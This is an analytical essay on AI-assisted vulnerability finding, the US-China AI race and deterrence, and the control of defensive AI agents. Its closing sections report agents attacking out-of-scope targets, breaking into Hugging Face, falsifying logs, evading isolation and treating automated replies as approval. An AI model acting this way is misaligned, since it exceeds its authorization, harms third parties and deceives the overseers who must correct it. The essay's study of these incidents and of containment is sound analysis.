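| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

"Upstream" means in the original project. A company that built the project's code into its own product still has to add the fix, and its customers then have to install the new version. Anthropic acknowledges that a patch counted in this column may not be widely installed. The partner survey has the same limit, so neither set of figures measures the last of the five steps.

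The ledger had 7,349 entries on that date, and Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares those 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products alongside its analysis, so it has a reason to attract attention with a harsh verdict. Its individual numbers do match Anthropic's.

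That comparison is too harsh because it compares finished repairs with unchecked guesses. Anthropic's count of 629 upstream patches is also better than the 217, because it includes fixes that maintainers released without answering the report. The 629 patches are about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws that maintainers had heard about. That is still low, though some of the reports were wrong.

VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as entries that turned out to describe the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise is evidence of sloppy counting more than of lost time. Better evidence for VulnCheck's worry comes from an earlier article by its researcher Patrick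 Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about finding so many vulnerabilities and patching almost none. He also objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. Companies have a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and Anthropic's ledger partly addresses his objection. Each entry contains a hash, like those Anthropic published in April, that can prove when the company recorded a finding but not that the finding is a real vulnerability. There is no such ledger for the partners' 129,000 flaws.

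### How many of the findings are real and serious

Outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but those make up only about 17 percent of the candidates. Echo, a software supply chain company, had raised the same problem with the May 22 figures, when reviewers had checked 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8 percent. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Echo thought the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. If reviewers start with the most convincing candidates, a smaller share of the rest will turn out to be real.

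Mythos Preview also overestimated how serious its findings were. Echo looked at 27 flaws listed in the CVE catalog, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one of those ratings held after independent scoring and review by maintainers. Of the model's 27 ratings, 14 differed from the reviewed ones, and 13 of those 14 were too high.

One of these flaws was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos Preview rated it critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, since the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. A model can't easily determine from source code alone who holds such credentials in practice.

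A larger comparison had similar results. Garrity reports that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. A high figure for Claude is expected, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious. The gap is still a problem, because maintainers with little time have to decide what to fix first.

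The worst case in the public record is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received reports of five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview. After hours of checking, his team found one real vulnerability of low severity, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Anthropic later sent many more reports, 45 by November 6 according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tracked, the curl team had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still undecided.

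curl's maintainers rejected about three-quarters of the reports they had judged, while outside reviewers rejected about 6 percent of theirs. The two groups judged different reports and used different standards, since the reviewers count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it. People have also searched curl very thoroughly, so fewer real flaws remain to be found. On neglected software, a model with the same tendency to raise false alarms would have a smaller share of its reports rejected.

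False alarms use up time that maintainers need for patches. If checking a report takes two hours and one report in four is real, a maintainer spends eight hours on average to find each real flaw before starting to fix it. If 94 percent are real, that falls to just over two hours.

### A backlog that grows faster than the repairs

In the eight weeks between VulnCheck's snapshots of September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings, or nearly 1,500 a week. The number it had marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15, or about two a week.

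The ledger undercounts fixes, so the dashboard's count of upstream patches is a fairer measure. That count rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, or about 26 a week. On November 2, maintainers had 4,458 reports for which Anthropic knew of no patch. At 26 patches a week, working through those reports would take 171 weeks, or more than three years, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Many of the reports from Anthropic's model may be wrong, but the backlog would still be a serious problem. If three-quarters turned out not to be vulnerabilities, as happened at curl, about 1,100 real flaws would remain. Patching them at the same rate would take about ten months, longer than the estimated head start of four to seven months.

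In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before publication, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing the fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also wrote that the more serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but an average from the first weeks of a program can include only patches finished quickly.

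The first reason no longer explains much. Anthropic and its reviewers had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by May 22, so all of these were more than five months old by November 2. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from this group, about 60 percent of the reports would still have no known patch. The share without a patch may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

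Anthropic's main change since then has been to let maintainers do more of the checking. On October 8, it launched a scanner for open-source projects, partly modeled on Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers can request a scan and sort through the results themselves. By the launch, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November figure was lower, at 3,225, probably because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates.

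The scanner avoids the wait for an outside reviewer, and maintainers can judge better than outsiders what a flaw in their software could do. But in many projects the people who check reports also write the patches, so the scanner moves work to the step that was already slow. Participation is voluntary, which should limit the harm. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic conceded at the launch that some maintainers find Claude's severity ratings inflated.

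Cornelißen prefers the opposite approach. His small AI scanning service checks every finding and includes evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and he says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He is describing his own service, and 120 findings are far easier to check than 38,000, but the roughly 96 fixes suggest that careful reports can get maintainers to fix problems.

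In August, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for the slower steps, provided through a Defender Advantage Fund. According to TNW (2026), the fund will support patches for live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automated scanning and patching methods that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such designs could help most over time, because a project that removes the cause of many flaws doesn't have to patch each one. Credits pay for a model's work, though, and maintainers still have to find time to review what it produces.

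Too many reports can also end the secrecy that a head start depends on. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because it was receiving so many from all sources. Anyone can now read about such a flaw on the same day as curl's developers. Curl still takes reports of more serious flaws in private.

### What attackers do with a patched flaw

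Few of the published flaws seem to have helped attackers so far. VulnCheck counted 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all entries published in 2026 by early November, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

The same result could mean that Glasswing worked. If defenders find a flaw first and install a fix everywhere, attackers should have no use for the flaw. It could also mean that the flaws were hard to exploit, or that attackers had easier ways in. A rate of two in 442 is hard to interpret without the rate for similar flaws that people found by older methods. VulnCheck's count also leaves out attacks that nobody has detected.

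One of the two exploited flaws was in Ghost, a program for running websites. The flaw let anyone read a site's database, even without an account. An earlier warning would help if attackers used the flaw before Ghost's developers had a patch. If they used it against sites that hadn't installed the patch, the owners of those sites needed to act faster.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what the developers changed. AI has made it cheap to turn that knowledge into a working attack. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to turn a known Linux flaw into a way to take complete control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000 of computing, though they had to combine it with a second flaw that the model found. A team that can do this can break into a company that is slow to update without discovering a new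 vulnerability.

Owners of vulnerable systems are often slow to patch them. Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by Moody's, the credit-rating company, that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If an attacker needs a day to exploit a flaw and a company needs three months to patch it, the company is exposed for nearly all of that time, however early the software's developer learned about the flaw.

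The problem is worse for software inside other products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker imitate a bank's website. The library's developers have patched it, but a manufacturer that put wolfSSL into a device still has to update the device's software and get the update to every owner. Some manufacturers may no longer support their devices.

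For this reason, Anthropic advises network operators to use protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping detailed logs. These reduce the damage from both undiscovered flaws and known flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be the share of the software's users who have a fixed version, which researchers could estimate 30 and 90 days after each upstream patch. The 629 patches would be a substantial achievement if 95 percent of users had them, but if only 20 percent did, most users would have gained very little. Developers whose software updates automatically could supply these numbers easily, while makers of devices that never report back could not.

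Researchers could tell which step is failing if they knew when a defender found each flaw, when a patch was released and when the first known attack occurred. Attacks after the patch point to slow installation. Attacks between discovery and patch point to slow checking, reporting or repair. If attacks came before discovery, defenders had no head start on that flaw.

Neither measurement would show whether breaches became less common. To find out, researchers would have to compare successful attacks on organizations inside and outside programs such as Glasswing. It would be better to compare how attack rates changed over time than the rates themselves, because Anthropic chose large organizations that attackers already wanted to break into. If successful attacks on members fell from 10 to 9 per 100 organizations while attacks on similar outsiders rose from 10 to 14, membership might have prevented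 about 5 per 100. Anthropic added members in stages, so researchers could also check whether each group improved after it joined.

Even this comparison could overstate or understate the program's overall benefit. Attackers who find members too difficult to attack may turn to outsiders, which would make the program look better overall than it is. But outsiders also benefit when a member fixes software that everybody uses. If a patch for Linux protects both groups equally, its effect would not show up in the comparison.

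## Whether a coalition's lead can be held and used without provoking its rivals

Cyber defenders lose their head start when criminals get a similar model. The entente needs a head start over rival governments, which can do much more to shorten it. They can copy the coalition's models, speed up their own work or attack its data centers. Amodei's strategy therefore requires that the coalition be ahead in AI, that it stay ahead until it can turn its lead into military or diplomatic strength, and that its rivals not strike or sabotage its projects in the meantime.

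### The size of the gap

In May 2026, Anthropic cited estimates that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic has a stake in the question because it wants tighter chip controls. The British finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks suggests a similar gap, although it doesn't compare countries directly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore has a lead, but it is probably well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028.

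Researchers measure the gap by how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score on a test. This works only for models that outsiders can use. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and reports that Chinese laboratories also seem to be keeping their best models private. The gap between the two countries' best systems could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models.

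A lead measured in months also doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in ability. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every year. A model that is six months ahead can then handle tasks about 1.4 times as long. If the length doubles every four months, a six-month lead means tasks about 2.8 times as long. Faster progress makes a short lead more valuable, and it means a coalition gives up more ability relative to its rivals with each month it spends on extra testing.

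### Chips and copying

Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, a second-tier model but the best American chip they can legally buy. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. For the coalition, the low demand means that China has less computing power now than it could have, but also that Washington can no longer cut off the companies that switch to Chinese chips.

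In November 2026, the US Commerce Department also moved against the overseas data centers that Anthropic had complained about in May. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so the rule's effect may depend largely on whether they know who rents their machines. The coalition's lead depends on American politics as well as Chinese engineering. The same week, President Trump suggested letting Nvidia sell China its better Blackwell chips in two or three years, by which time newer designs should have overtaken them.

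The public evidence on distillation comes mostly from the American companies whose models Chinese developers allegedly copied. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own data pipelines, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door" on which they depend. Copying is therefore probably common, but the evidence doesn't show how many months of the gap it has closed, which the entente needs to know.

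A developer that only copies can approach the leader but can't pass it, so distillation by itself would shorten the coalition's lead without ending it. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories also use American models to speed up their own research, which could take them further than copying alone.

### From a better model to a military advantage

Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new AI ability "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software, such as a tool that breaks into networks or a program that coordinates drones an army already owns. New hardware takes longer because people have to design it, build it and learn to use it.

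The coalition's lead in deploying military AI equals its lead in models, plus the time its rival takes to put a model to military use, minus the time the coalition takes. Suppose the coalition is eight months ahead in models and needs 18 months to field a new drone. If its rival also needs 18 months, the coalition's drones arrive eight months earlier. If the rival needs only 12 months, they arrive two months earlier, and if the rival needs eight, the rival's drones arrive first.

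The coalition's options in those months depend on the weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang distinguish two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, but those adversaries would still have a working nuclear deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat that deterrent, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher.

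China could probably refuse the entente's bargain as long as it kept its deterrent. Refusing would be much harder if the coalition gained a strategic monopoly, so rivals have the most reason to prevent the lead that would help the coalition most.

### Tegmark's race without a winner

Tegmark thinks the coalition would never get to use its lead. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that if the West scales up AI quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety to finish first. He calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an arms race, the winner would not end up better off than the loser. Nobody could control the AI that the winner had built, so both would lose badly as soon as either finished.

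His argument depends on AGI being hard to control. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and he considers it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control it in time. He says most of the research trains language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and he thinks research on controlling such combinations has barely begun.

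Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He wouldn't believe a company that claimed to have a secret one, because even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AI. But a company might keep its plan secret because the details would also help its competitors build AGI sooner.

Still, events since 2024 have made his worry harder to dismiss. VOA cites a report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. In November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

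Tegmark would have governments promote "tool AI" instead. This resembles Drexler's services, but Tegmark defines it as AI that people can control, so an agent would qualify if its developers could show that people can control it. Each government would require its companies to quantify the risk, as aviation regulators do for jet engines, and nobody could deploy AGI until its developer could quantify its risk. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

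A country that adopts safety standards for AGI might give up a great deal of military power if its rival doesn't, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Countries adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft without waiting for their rivals, but a country that insists on safe airliners gives up little military power even if its rival doesn't.

### How control changes the game

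A table shows how much each side's expected payoff depends on keeping control of the AI. Suppose a coalition and a rival each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The side that builds it first and keeps control gains 100, and the other gets 0. If the AI escapes control, both lose 100. If both hold back, each gains 60 from safer AI. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. Each pair in the table lists the coalition's expected payoff first.

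| Choices | Control is certain | Control is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only the coalition races | 100, 0 | 0, −50 |
| Only the rival races | 0, 100 | −50, 0 |
| Both race | 50, 50 | −25, −25 |

If control is certain, each side does better by racing. It gets 100 instead of 60 if the other side holds back, and 50 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both therefore race and get 50, although both would have gotten 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Drexler's table.

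If each side has a 50 percent chance of controlling the AI it builds, a side whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and 0 by racing. Racing is better only if it expects the rival to race, since it then gets −25 instead of −50. With these payoffs, holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint once the chance of control falls below 80 percent. Tegmark's suicide race is the extreme case, in which nobody can control the AI and both sides get −100 if either of them races.

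*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer to stop if each can trust the other to stop too. It concludes that cooperation to control superintelligence's development is preferable and achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

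Holding back can require fairly little trust. Suppose the chance of control is 50 percent and the coalition thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 60q − 50(1 − q) to the coalition and racing is worth −25(1 − q), so holding back is better once q passes about 29 percent.

But the two sides may disagree about how likely people are to keep control of advanced AI. If China's leaders thought the chance was 90 percent and America's thought it was 50, the Chinese would do better to race no matter what the Americans did. The Americans, knowing this, would race too. Persuading a rival that AI is hard to control could therefore help the coalition more than a few extra months of lead.

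### Why a decisive lead invites attack

People who want to race to superintelligence assume that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that a rational rival that shares this view of superintelligence will treat an American project as a threat to its survival, so a race makes war between great powers more likely. They also think a race raises the risks of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

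To see why the rival's belief matters, suppose it can attack the coalition's data centers. If the attack succeeds without starting a war, the old balance of power returns, which is worth 50 to the rival. A war is worth −100. If losing the race is worth 0, the rival gains by attacking as long as the chance of war is below one-third. If losing is worth −50, because the coalition could then dictate terms, the rival would accept a chance of up to two-thirds. The more decisive a coalition says its lead will be, the more risk its rival should be willing to take to prevent it.

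Fighting might start over Taiwan, which is central to the production of AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Fear of a new weapon doesn't always lead to an attack, though. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

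### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The rivals have reason to do this because they are in danger whether or not the state can control its AI. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid.

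In the payoff table, a lone racer expects 100 when control is certain. If sabotage stops the project with probability s and leaves the racer with nothing, the expected payoff falls to 100(1 − s). Once s passes 40 percent, this is less than the 60 expected from not racing, which would remove the temptation to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that leading AI powers are already in this position, but keeping it stable will take work. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to make data centers more transparent and put them far from cities. They also want the United States to compete in AI weapons and chip-making. A coalition could keep a lead under this arrangement, but a rival might see the "robust military superiority" that Amodei wants as the start of a strategic monopoly.

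The proposal drew commentaries from David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, and from Mazarr, a co-author of RAND's set of national AI strategies. Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on the changes the proposal would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Those conditions are hard to meet. A rival has to notice a dangerous project, recognize when it crosses a line and be able to stop it. A nuclear test is hard to hide, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look like any other from the outside. Sabotage may also cause only a delay. If each cyberattack sets the coalition back two months, a rival that is eight months behind has to succeed four times to catch up, and the coalition will improve its security after each attack.

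Better cyber defense could make this kind of deterrence less stable. If American companies use AI to fix the flaws in their data centers' software, a rival can no longer interfere through cyberattacks, its mildest option. It would then have to choose between accepting the coalition's lead and attacking the data centers physically, which is much more likely to start a war.

### The case for leading anyway

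Supporters of the entente reply that holding back is dangerous too. Anthropic warns that if Chinese models lead, an authoritarian government will shape the rules for AI and automate repression on a scale that human enforcers could never manage. The table scores losing the race at 0, but this argument implies a lower score. Suppose the coalition considers losing as bad as losing control of AI, at −100, and the chance of keeping control is 50 percent. The coalition would then need to be about 45 percent confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 29 percent, before holding back itself.

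But if its rival held back, the coalition would still do better by holding back than by racing, because the fear of losing doesn't affect that comparison. Fear of an autocratic victory is therefore a good reason to demand reliable verification, but not by itself a reason to race against a rival that has stopped.

Anthropic may be right that a clear lead is more stable than a close race once everybody has accepted that lead. The danger comes while the coalition is pulling ahead, when its rival can still interfere and expects to be weaker later. Anthropic has publicly asked American policymakers to secure a commanding lead by 2028, which gives a rival that thinks they can succeed a reason to act sooner.

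Amodei's remaining reply is that a lead gives developers time to be careful. Given the payoffs in the table, racing against a rival that holds back would be justified only if the extra care raised the chance of control above 80 percent. Care that effective would answer Tegmark's objection but strengthen Katzke and Futerman's, because a coalition that can reliably control superintelligence can also reliably use it against others, which gives the rival more to fear.

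### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI while they compete over it. In September 2026, they held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

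In a speech on November 10, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a small step toward Tegmark's shared standards, though exchanging methods doesn't commit anyone to delaying a model that fails a test.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, but VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account was more general. Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

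Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Unless each side can check that the other is complying, the agreement does little to build the trust both need to stop racing.

The chip dispute meanwhile got worse. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new export rule. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire in late November. A rival can therefore impose economic costs on a coalition that pursues a lead, without attacking or sabotaging anything.

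It is hard to tell from these talks whether rivals can make agreements when neither is ahead, because the United States led throughout. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more room to approve discussions. His view supports the entente argument that strength makes cooperation easier. But the US lead was perhaps several months when the talks began, so they didn't require the one- or two-year lead that Anthropic wants.

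A longer lead might still produce better agreements. McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship can support, and Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The governments scheduled their next round of dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

The incident channel could be useful whichever side is ahead. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might think Washington had attacked it, and the researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree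 on which ones to pass on to each other. He also thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that quickly reports an accident with its newest system also reveals to its rival something about what that system can do.

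## Whether defensive AI stays under human control

Two American companies have already had the kind of accident that the incident channel between the United States and China would cover. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Defenders want AI with the same skills, so the break-in matters to every strategy that would use AI for protection, especially those that give AI systems a lot of freedom.

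### How much freedom each strategy gives its AI

Drexler gives his security services the least autonomy. Each has a bounded task, and he notes that his proposal does "not presuppose a solution to AGI alignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. He reasons that a system with limited time and resources has little reason to gather power, whereas one with an open-ended goal can always use more. He still wants further study of the conditions under which a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

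Buterin wants people to stay involved at every stage of AI development. For now, he wants developers to build tools instead of highly autonomous agents. Next, virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces and myoelectrics (sensors that read the electrical activity of muscles) would tighten the feedback between people and AI. Eventually, superintelligence would be a close combination of people and machines. He calls the tools he wants "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant wearable robots of Japanese fiction. A suit moves when its wearer moves, so he thinks it wouldn't do anything catastrophic unless the wearer wanted it to.

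Faster interfaces would partly fix the main drawback of tools, which is the delay while they wait for human input. If a defender has to approve 1,000 actions, entering the approvals takes nearly three hours by keyboard at 10 seconds each, but about eight minutes through a brain-computer interface at half a second each. However, the interface shortens only the time it takes to enter an approval. If the defender also needs a minute to understand each action, the job takes more than 16 hours with either device.

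Amodei expects the AIs in his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to work on their own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. To explain the risks, he imagines 50 million of them, each working ten times as fast as a person. If a million people supervised them, each supervisor would be responsible for as much work as 500 people do.

He needs the workers to be aligned because he thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He doesn't think AI training makes a takeover inevitable, or even probable. In his company's research, models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text instead of single-mindedly pursuing one goal. But he finds it plausible that some model will be intelligent, persistent, destructive and hard to control. He also warns that tests may miss the problem, since models behave differently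 in different circumstances.

The cyber defense programs already use AI systems of this kind. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can look for flaws without a person guiding each step. Some products limit the AI in ways similar to Drexler's. Claude Security, for example, does not let customers instruct the AI.

### Why defense pulls toward autonomy

Attackers can now leave a model running overnight, and defenders who wait for people to act will fall behind. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December. Two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an attack of that length begun at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end by 9:30 on Saturday morning.

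The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. It had no security staff, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he nevertheless advised organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to monitor their systems continuously, but few could do that by hand.

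The work is also hard to follow because it is so long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if nine-tenths of that was text the model was rereading, the rest would be about 5.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 365 hours to read it.

By November, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the nearly 38,000 suspected flaws that Anthropic had found by scanning open-source software. Such a backlog adds to the pressure to let AI systems do more of the checking, patching and installing by themselves, which is the obvious way to clear it.

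Drexler expected this pressure in 2019 and thought it a surprisingly weak reason to give up control. He accepted that some situations require superhuman speed, but he considered these tactical. Strategic choices could still be "deliberated at a human pace", with AI services preparing excellent options for people to choose from.

Hospital managers, for example, could authorize a security service in advance to disconnect any infected computer. The service could then disconnect one within a second at 3 a.m. without waking anybody. A manager would still have to approve shutting down the whole network or breaking into the attacker's server. If stopping an attack takes 200 steps and each approval takes ten minutes, approving every step takes 33 hours, while approving only the ten most serious takes less than two.

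The division is hard to maintain because small tactical actions can add up to a strategic one. A service that disconnects one computer a second will have disconnected 300 in five minutes, which may be every computer in the hospital. The managers could require it to ask for permission after 20, but that works only if the service respects the limit and someone is available at any hour to answer.

### Agents that went outside their tests

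Some AI agents broke the limits set for them in 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

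At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a full simulation with the cyber safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

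AISI also had an incident in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, across 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### Failures of containment or of the models

The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic similarly believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline, as intended, and that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack.

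Better isolation would therefore have prevented much of the harm so far, but weak isolation doesn't explain why the agents tried to attack outside systems. Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI says the instructions in AISI's incident identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. In the simulated tests, Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to forbid this.

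Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is a bad sign for Drexler's division of labor, in which asking for permission protects people only if someone who understands the request answers it.

To study Mythos 5's motive, Anthropic reran the model from points midway through its incident. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognize that a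 system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and been reckless in pursuing its task. In a simulated version of the incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic built the scenario to provoke this behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in normal work.

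Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks better test security isn't enough to contain AI agents. She calls it a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), because the agents trying to get out will be much more capable in six months. AISI also expects isolation and monitoring to become less reliable as models improve.

Her argument is stronger for defensive work. A tester can cut an agent off from the internet, but a hospital can't protect its network with an agent that has no access to it. The agent may need passwords, permission to change live systems, and fewer safeguards than the public version. The hospital can still restrict which systems the agent reaches and keep records of what it does, but an agent with enough power to be useful also has enough to do damage. Capable defensive agents are therefore dangerous in themselves,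 though good engineering can make them much less so.

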